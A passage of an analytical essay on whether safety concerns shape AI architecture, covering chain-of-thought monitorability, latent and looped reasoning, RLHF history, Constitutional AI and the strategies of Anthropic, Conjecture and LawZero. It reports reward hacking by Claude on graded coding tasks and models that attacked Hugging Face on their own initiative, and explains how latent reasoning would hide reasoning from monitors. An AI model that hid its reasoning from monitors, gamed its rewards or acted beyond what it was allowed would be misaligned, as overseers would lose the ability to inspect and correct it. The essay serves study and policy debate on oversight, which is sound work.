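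This makes it harder to estimate what developers sacrifice to keep reasoning readable. Better text prediction is the basic aim of pretraining, and a developer that gave it up would lose most of its progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that better prediction goes with less readable reasoning, and asks all leading laboratories to publish their own figures. If the link holds, avoiding loops would slow the loss of readability but not stop it, so the same sacrifice would improve safety less with each generation of models.

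The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that 13 models had little control over their written reasoning, and that more training after pretraining tended to reduce this control. The November study found that reinforcement learning could increase it. Training data may explain part of the difference. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reasoning sometimes became easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning, but only with suitable data, and that variety in the data was important. Developers would give up much less by changing the data than by changing the architecture.

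The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. These tests were not designed to separate the effect of architecture from everything else that changed between models.

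There is also some evidence that the form of reasoning matters less than participants in the debate suggest. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compares written reasoning with two kinds of latent reasoning on mathematics and general questions. The type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internal numbers made more difference than whether the reasoning was written or latent. This is more reassuring for laboratories, which can examine the internals of their own models, than for customers and independent researchers who see only text. If reasoning became latent, these outsiders would lose the evidence that written reasoning provides.

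### From small models to leading ones

Most controlled comparisons involve models far smaller than the ones people worry about. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, tests Coconut and a similar method on three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Small models fail at many tasks that require long plans, so they give little idea of how much a leading model could gain from planning without writing its plans out. They also can't show whether existing translation methods would still work on a model that had developed its own way of representing ideas.

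The measured penalties could also shrink or grow. Engineers have spent years improving ordinary transformers, while most alternatives have had one research team and a few months. Some of the measured penalty therefore comes from lack of practice and would shrink if more people worked on the design. But the penalty for the 2022 formula grew with model size before the extra step removed it, so a penalty that looks acceptable in a small test might become too large in a bigger one.

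A direct test would be to train two models as large as the leading ones on the same data with the same computing budget, one with loops and one without, and compare their abilities and how well people could monitor them. Few organisations besides the leading laboratories could afford this, and a laboratory that found a large advantage for loops would have a strong commercial reason to keep the result secret.

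## Case history: safety research methods that the whole field adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a safety project and became the standard way to turn a text predictor into a helpful chatbot. It changed how developers train models but not the models' architecture. RLHF added less than 2% to the developer's computing bill in its first commercial use and gave customers a better product, whereas weight-sparse networks can multiply that bill by hundreds.

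### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Such a formula is hard to write for a task like scrambling an egg, and a system that maximises a crude one may do something its designers didn't want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind connected this difficulty with worries about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. They proposed that a system should learn its reward from people's choices.

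In their experiments a program controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, while the program practised getting high scores from the reward model. All of this ran at the same time, so people kept judging fresh behaviour as the program improved. If A and B are the scores of the two clips, the reward model predicts:

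chance that a person prefers the first clip = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

If two clips score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked. If the person picks the second anyway, training lowers the first clip's score and raises the second's. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that Akrour and others had taken the same basic approach by 2012, though only with much simpler tasks. But most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

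### From summaries to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models, as a step towards systems that help people judge work too difficult for them to assess alone. A prototype in mid-2017 was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first language project in 2019.

The next project focused on summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries.

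A model that trains against a reward model may discover strange outputs that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, a summary that the new model is 100 times as likely to write as the original model loses 0.23 points. The researchers said the work was motivated by safety. They argued that a summariser's mistakes are easy to spot and do little damage, but that more powerful systems will make subtler and more dangerous ones.

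OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to almost everything customers asked of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they produced the resulting InstructGPT models:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts.
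2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI thought that InstructGPT's training mainly brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with a prompt. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers put examples in GPT-3's prompt. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often when summarising or answering questions about a given text. But when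 instructed to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

The largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days to train with RLHF, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some original training text. Ouyang and colleagues cared about the loss because developers might not adopt a safety technique that makes models worse.

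InstructGPT became the default for OpenAI's business customers in January 2022, after more than a year of trials. This was the first time the company had used its alignment research in a product, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, after training it with the same methods and adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022).

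Other laboratories soon adopted RLHF. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, described its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, and DeepMind described a similar chatbot, Sparrow, that September. Meta used the method for Llama 2, an open-weight model it released in July 2023. Human preferences are still a common source of reward in 2026. Many developers now use simpler versions, such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

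### Would others have done it anyway?

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano said that RLHF was going to happen at some point and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". His post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF, and that more people would have turned to RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

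Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed in the comments. He believed that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, no laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by about 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its easy chat interface and to progress in the underlying models since GPT-3.

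Comparisons between products do not settle the dispute. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, but their pretraining data may also have differed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently did not use RLHF, was hostile to some users in February 2023. Habryka took this as evidence that alternatives to RLHF were not commercially viable. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Google's LaMDA had avoided some of the same faults without RLHF.

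InstructGPT offers a better comparison, because Ouyang and colleagues tested it against a version trained only with the first step, imitation. Raters preferred the full method to this version about 73% of the time. They preferred models trained on two rival collections of instructions, FLAN and T0, to this version less than 30% of the time. One round of imitation was therefore clearly worse than the full method. However, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described a stronger alternative in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. People could have edited the model's answers, trained it on the corrections and repeated the process several times. Schulman thought this could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though it would not have been easy.

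Nobody can check the estimates that are expressed in weeks, and they concern powerful AI as a whole, which depends on far more than one training method. It is easier to judge how much sooner the method itself became standard. Training on human judgements had limited commercial value until language models could do useful work, and GPT-3 reached that point only in 2020. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA. Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, turned to language models after GPT-3 and might well have tried something similar. DeepMind's Sparrow is weaker evidence that others were close, because Irving, who worked on it, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI.

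Without the safety researchers, some form of training on human judgements would probably have become standard one or two years later than it did. Few others were working on it, as Habryka rightly says, but I agree with Christiano that a company with a capable and badly behaved model would soon have looked for a remedy. That remedy might have involved more human editing and less reinforcement learning, which could have mattered later, when developers used reinforcement learning to train models that write long chains of thought.

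### Scaling laws

One participant in the same discussion thought safety-motivated researchers had sped up AI more by helping to build large language models in the first place. Dario Amodei, who led safety teams at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that the teams wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. RLHF was therefore one reason to build bigger models.

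In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Four of the authors, including Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or computing power. When data and computing power are plentiful:

error is proportional to parameters^−0.076

Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce the error by about 16%, and a hundred times as many by about 30%. A developer could use cheap small models to predict how well an expensive one would perform. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, so that it would have time to make the model safe before competitors caught up.

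Other researchers quickly took up the result. DeepMind corrected it in 2022, showing that developers should increase training data in step with parameters. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, trained on more text, beat an earlier DeepMind model four times as large. Developers still use scaling curves to plan large training runs.

Other labs could have found the pattern, since researchers at Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017, but few acted on it. Hao reports that Google's leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and that Chinese companies also waited for evidence of commercial success. However, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford were already pursuing larger language models, and Sutskever had believed in scale for years. Amodei's group probably brought the race to scale forward by a year or more, though its contribution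 is hard to separate from theirs. If so, this is the largest effect of any case here, and it strengthened the paradigm of huge, opaque networks.

### AI feedback and written principles

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and people may be unable to judge the work of very capable systems. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic addressed both problems in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles, and rewrote them. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers according to the same principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm in training the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers said they wanted to use AI to help supervise other AI as systems become more capable.

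Within a year, Google researchers had found that AI feedback on summaries worked about as well as human feedback. Makers of open-weight models began using stronger models to grade their training data. In December 2024, OpenAI described a related method in which models learn the text of the company's safety rules and reason about them before answering. Anthropic still trains Claude on a written constitution and published a new version in January 2026.

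AI feedback would almost certainly have spread without a safety motive because it is much cheaper than paying people. Anthropic may have made this happen some months sooner. The written principles are more distinctive of safety-motivated work, since a developer who only wanted cheap grades would have had less reason to write and publish them.

### Process supervision

Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Safety researchers liked process supervision because a model rewarded only for the result may reach it by steps that nobody would approve of. DeepMind researchers compared the two approaches on school mathematics in 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) extended this comparison, using about 800,000 human labels of individual steps.

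Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a model that picks the best of many attempted solutions. The model picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers. The researchers hoped that the better performance would encourage others to adopt the method, which they also considered safer.

Others did try it, and by the end of 2023 a team in China had found a way to label steps automatically. But developers of the leading reasoning models rewarded final answers instead. DeepSeek listed step-by-step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its R1 model in January 2025. The team found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the grader. R1 learned mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. Outcome rewards remain central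 to training reasoning models in 2026, though some developers use step-level graders to choose between solutions. Many safety researchers now also advise against rewarding or punishing the chain of thought, because they fear this would teach models to disguise their reasoning.

Process supervision seems not to have changed the field's direction. It outperformed outcome supervision in a careful test, but it needed much more labelling, and outcome supervision proved good enough for what developers wanted.

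### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability research has influenced architecture in at least one case. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which describes induction heads, small mechanisms inside transformers that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head finds the first "Harry" and raises the probability of "Potter". These heads tend to form at the point in training when models suddenly get better at using earlier parts of a text. The researchers hoped that understanding such mechanisms would help people find safety problems.

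Other researchers turned the finding into a design test. State-space models process text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so they need less computation than attention does on long texts. But they had lagged behind transformers in language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues found that existing versions did badly on a small induction task and a similar memory task. Their new layer, H3, could store earlier tokens and compare them with later ones, and it solved the induction task. Gu and Dao built on H3 in *Mamba* (2023). Their model continued patterns across a million tokens after training on sequences of 256. Nvidia and the Israeli company AI21 have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

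The induction test probably saved these designers some time, but other memory tests already existed and might have exposed the same weakness. The designers wanted faster models, not safer ones, and Mamba layers are not obviously easier to interpret than attention layers. Attention at least shows which earlier words a layer is using, whereas Mamba mixes them together in a running summary.

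## Case history: how safety-focused laboratories chose their architectures

Safety concerns determined the basic design at a few small laboratories but, judging by public statements, at none of the leading ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large neural networks of the usual kind and then try to make them safe. Conjecture and LawZero rejected that approach because they considered it dangerous. By late 2026, Anthropic had one of the strongest models in the world and Conjecture was winding down. LawZero had received a little over $35 million in donations and had published a mathematical case for a design it had not yet fully specified.

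Laboratories' statements are weak evidence about their motives. Leading developers treat their architectures as trade secrets, so outsiders often can't check whether a model matches its developer's stated preference. A company that picked transformers because they worked best can later describe the choice as good for safety. Safety may also have influenced more designs than outsiders can tell, since if a team dropped a promising design because nobody could have monitored it, the public would see only another ordinary model.

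### Adding safety work to the usual design

Anthropic's founders led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. A footnote in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they did this work for a safety-related reason, because they wanted a model that could engage with human values. Amodei gave Karen Hao much the same reason in 2019, so the founders probably didn't invent it afterwards. But it only explains why they worked on language. It doesn't explain why they used transformers, which already performed best on language.

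Anthropic made interpretability research central from the start. Its researchers also tried changing the network's architecture with softmax linear units, but outsiders cannot tell whether any version of Claude used them.

Anthropic stated a preference for one training method on safety grounds, but then trained its models much as its competitors did. In 2023 it thought that "process-oriented learning", essentially process supervision, might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. It suggested that limiting training to this method might be the simplest way to reduce many dangers. But its own reports of Claude cheating on automatically graded programming tasks show that it went on to use outcome rewards. The company had said that it would change its plans as it learned more, and step-by-step rewards had disappointed others.

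Google DeepMind's safety researchers work inside a company that would have built frontier models anyway. Their April 2025 safety plan assumes that frontier AI will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future, and much of their work goes into tools for examining current models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a DeepMind release from December 2025 as the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. Researchers can use them to look for gaps between the reasoning a model writes and its internal state. DeepMind researchers also devised a measure called opaque serial depth, but it is not publicly known whether anyone at Google has used it to reject an architecture.

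Safe Superintelligence fits this group only loosely, because even if it has abandoned the dominant design, safety may not be the reason. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded the company in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without the distraction of products and revenue targets. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, recounts that the company planned to advance safety and capability together, which it called scaling "in peace". According to The Decoder, Sutskever also spoke of a new direction that departs from his earlier work. In a November 2025 interview, he criticised the capability of existing models. He said that they generalise far worse than people do, and that more data and computing power would be unlikely to bring another leap like those of the past decade.

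SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the funding of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at more than $7 billion and its valuation at $32 billion. A July 2026 deal with Nvidia was to give the company roughly ten times its previous computing power. At that point it had released no notable model or research paper. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first model might be close, but no release seems to have followed. Nvidia saw some of the secret research before it invested, but the public has no way to tell what the design is or what would make it safe.

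### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's case for building leading models rests on roughly five premises, and critics have an answer to each.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not cautious people build it. As Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Critics reply that every well-funded competitor makes the bus go faster. Amodei also thinks people can change the order in which things are built, which leaves room for the idea of building a different kind of AI first.

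2. Safety researchers need frontier models. Anthropic gave four reasons. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how their methods change with scale, and convincing evidence of danger would probably have to come from large models. Conjecture argued that researchers should exhaust what they could learn from existing systems before anyone pushed the frontier further. Amodei concedes part of this, since he says that outsiders can study many aspects of interpretability without huge computing resources. The premise also favours whichever design is already in front. Lessons from large transformers may not carry over to other designs, so each year of such research leaves the alternatives comparatively less understood.

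3. Safety researchers have to build the models themselves. Work on a model's internals and training requires far more access than a customer gets. Open-weight models now provide much of that access, though not to the strongest systems, and a laboratory or a government could arrange more for outsiders.

4. Influence requires being competitive. Anthropic hopes to show that safer models are also more valuable, and Amodei invites rivals to invest in interpretability if they don't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from it. But a company that has to keep up is badly placed to refuse a dangerous design. *The Checklist*, an essay by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, lists missing "a transformative paradigm shift" among the threats to the company's safety work. If latent reasoning gave competitors a large lead, the same logic would push Anthropic to adopt it.

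5. The benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up AI. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off. It generally kept its capabilities research unpublished, and after training the first Claude in spring 2022 it held back public release until the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. That kind of restraint is hard for a market leader. By November 2026, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted the company's stock market listing, its Claude Fable 5.2 was at the frontier. Waiting for others to catch up would now mean giving up the competitive position that the fourth premise calls for. Amodei has since turned to legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports a new essay in which he set out what an AI law should include and described steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

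The second premise seems the strongest, because several of the methods in this history, including Constitutional AI, did need large models. However, none of the five premises is about architecture. A laboratory with an interpretable design that performed as well as a transformer would satisfy them all. Anthropic's reasoning leads to the dominant design only because the known alternatives, such as weight-sparse transformers, are too expensive. If an alternative became cheap enough, the same argument would support switching to it.

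### Making opaque models legible afterwards

A laboratory can more easily justify an opaque design if it expects to interpret the model later. Amodei's essay states this hope most clearly. He wants an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power.

Amodei cited some progress. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", combinations of units that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized commercial model. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean researchers had found at most about 3% of those in the medium-sized model.

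The timetable is the weakest part. Amodei bet that a reliable scan would arrive within 5 to 10 years, yet he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its stress tests of alignment, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. The deadline hasn't passed, but Hubinger's remark suggests that models are improving faster than the tools for auditing them.

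Amodei proposed more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to gain time. He did not propose designing networks to be easier to interpret. He describes the architecture, "usually some variant of the Transformer", as one of the conditions that people set before the system grows by itself.

### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

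Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a research community that released some of the largest open language models of its time. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called the race towards ever more general and powerful AI intrinsically dangerous and proposed a different kind of system.

Cognitive emulation would combine simpler parts that solve problems in roughly the way people do. Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Its engineers would minimize "Magic," computation that works without anyone knowing why, and keep track of where it remained. They hoped this would let them predict a system's abilities and keep those abilities near human level, which existing laws and institutions can handle.

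Conjecture admitted that this path was slower, and drew a comparison with chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, needed a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and was simpler in some ways and much stronger. Conjecture was asking engineers to go back to something closer to Deep Blue's method.

Conjecture also withheld most technical details because it feared helping others race ahead. Although this was consistent with its beliefs, it left few outsiders able to test or improve the design. Critics pointed out that other laboratories could not add pieces of cognitive emulation to their own systems, so the plan would matter only if Conjecture succeeded spectacularly. Another critic feared that a successful new architecture would attract imitators who copied its power and ignored its safeguards.

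Conjecture built its own language models and put cognitive emulation on top of them. Conjecture's *Our Story* compares language models to engines and the company's systems to aeroplanes. According to Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, the eventual product automated business workflows, using language models sparingly and training them for specific tasks. The product therefore still contained language models, which are opaque, but they had a smaller role.

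Conjecture had about $10 million of venture capital early on, far too little to compete with a leading laboratory. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending and joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. The closure shows how hard it is for a small company to establish a rival paradigm by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the design could have worked with more money and more published detail.

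Other companies sell models that are interpretable by design. Julius Adebayo, a founder of the start-up Guide Labs, showed with colleagues in 2018 that some popular tools for explaining image classifiers gave much the same picture even after they scrambled the network's weights. This is a good reason to distrust explanations made after a model has been trained. With about $9 million in early funding, Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model released in February 2026. Before producing each word, the model passes its internal numbers through a layer of labelled concepts. Mortgage lenders and others who must explain their decisions are natural customers for such a model, but Amodei hopes to win the same customers with tools that explain ordinary models.

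### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, changed the direction of his research in 2023 because of the rapid progress at private laboratories. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Bengio argues that today's models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn to win approval, so they may acquire goals that nobody chose. Scientist AI is supposed to make predictions about the world without wanting anything to happen in it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe four steps:

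1. Software rewrites the training material so that most of it becomes a record of who said what. An advertisement for a drug turns into "the manufacturer claimed that the drug works". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. "The drug works" is one of these statements, even if no record settles it, and the Predictor has to use it in explaining why people made the claims they did.
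3. On harder questions another component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges each one, and the system averages over the results. People can read these statements.
4. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much more likely a particular harm would become than if the system stayed silent. If the increase is above a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

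The Predictor should approximate Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

As an invented example, suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. Its manufacturer would praise it 90% of the time if it worked and 80% of the time if it didn't, so an advertisement praising it multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises the probability to 53%. A good trial would give a positive result 80% of the time if the drug worked and 5% of the time if it didn't, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability to about 94%. A model that only imitated its sources might repeat the advertisement.

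During training, nothing that happens because of the Predictor's answers may count for or against it. This rule, called consequence invariance, excludes most reinforcement learning. It also bars developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on how their forecasts turned out after release. A forecaster rewarded for forecasts that come true could learn to predict a bank run in order to cause one. LawZero's researchers can add the outcomes of its forecasts to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

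Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on how often training goes wrong:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped, before training, by how well they fit the data. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. R should be tiny because serious harm would usually require many false reassurances that fit together, and these are very unlikely to arise by accident. C should be modest because training never rewards harm.

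Nobody has measured either number for a real system, and C is harder to trust. A network might develop its own goals as a by-product of learning to predict well. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a network would either reveal its aims in its explanations or make coordinated errors that training penalises. They concede that this argument may not cover beliefs a network cannot put into words. The proof also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build around the Predictor. Everything else depends on the first step, for which the paper lists what the rewriting software must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm.

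LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of predictions, but a developer who switched to Scientist AI would have to give up the outcome rewards that helped make today's agents so capable, and it is not yet known how much performance would be lost. Adoption is easier because Scientist AI changes the data and the training method, while its Predictor could be an ordinary transformer running on ordinary chips.

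LawZero is unlikely to test this at full scale with its own money. It raised nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected this to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or until roughly the end of 2026. The staff has grown from 15 to about 30. A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million, but Safe Superintelligence has raised about 200 times as much.

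Scientist AI would probably reach the leading laboratories fastest as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other companies' agents, a use that LawZero promotes. A laboratory could install one without changing its own models, which makes adoption more likely but would leave the agents as opaque as before.

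## Case history: the effort to keep AI reasoning in readable text

Since 2025, safety researchers have tried to get every leading laboratory to keep its models reasoning in text people can read, as they already do. They ask less of developers than Conjecture or LawZero did, because developers don't have to build a new kind of system, only turn down designs that hide more of the reasoning, even if those designs perform better. The campaign had unusually broad support, including from people who make architecture decisions, but it produced almost no written commitments that a laboratory could break.

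### An appeal from rival laboratories

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., July 2025) had about forty authors. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as Redwood Research. The deep learning pioneers Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the paper. The authors wrote as individuals rather than for their employers, and none worked at a Chinese company.

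They described several ways readable reasoning could disappear. Heavy reinforcement learning on final answers does little to keep a model's reasoning legible. Developers might also train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and make it less informative in the process. Even training the final answers to please raters can affect the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both. Finally, they listed latent-reasoning architectures, citing Coconut and Geiping and colleagues' looped model.

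Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They were much more tentative about architecture, suggesting that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and explain the decision in the system card if they release the model. They also warned against firm commitments, because some forms of process supervision might make models safer while making their reasoning less informative.

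Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, turned the appeal into industry advice. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommended, "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs [chains of thought] for serial reasoning." The preference was to last until interpretability tools could provide similar insight.

The Forum called the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of latent reasoning, and suggested that a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable and its reasoning much less legible. This goes further than "all else equal", which taken literally makes readability only a tiebreaker. A tiebreaker would rarely matter, because a company has no reason to adopt an unfamiliar architecture that performs no better than its current one. The Forum gave no figure for how much capability a developer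 should sacrifice, and added that other considerations might override its advice.

OpenAI acted on the request for measurement by publishing a set of tests, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, in December 2025. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other laboratories could use the same measure.

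### The Astra report

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. The approach reportedly resembled Geiping and colleagues' method, which the 2025 paper had listed as a threat.

Hashim explains that the attraction was commercial. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a commentary from that week, quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. By that estimate, a model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion.

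The news came after several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July. Investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, works at Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation. He wrote that the Astra news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

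Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This calmed many critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it great news. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but thought a gradual move towards many loops would be very bad.

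The figure is less informative than it sounds because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, a newer model with 70 layers that runs 40 of them four times would go through 30 + (4 × 40) = 190 layers in sequence, which is within a factor of two. A fifth loop would bring the total to 230 and exceed the limit. With 64 loops, the total would be 2,590, about 26 times GPT-4's depth. The weights could be the same in all three cases. Greenblatt called the number of loops a possible "dial". He asked whether OpenAI could turn it up with little or no extra training, and whether the model would then perform better. Pachocki's statement does not answer either question.

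Researchers also disagree about whether doubling the depth is a small change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which giving a model about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks it could complete without written reasoning. At that rate, a model with twice the depth could complete tasks about six times as long. But loops probably help less than extra layers, and the experiments had several flaws.

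OpenAI's system card reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes. The company attributes the decrease to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the decrease was larger than the earlier trend in capability would suggest. Outsiders cannot tell how much the architecture contributed, because they have no version of Astra without loops to compare it with.

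### What OpenAI has promised and disclosed

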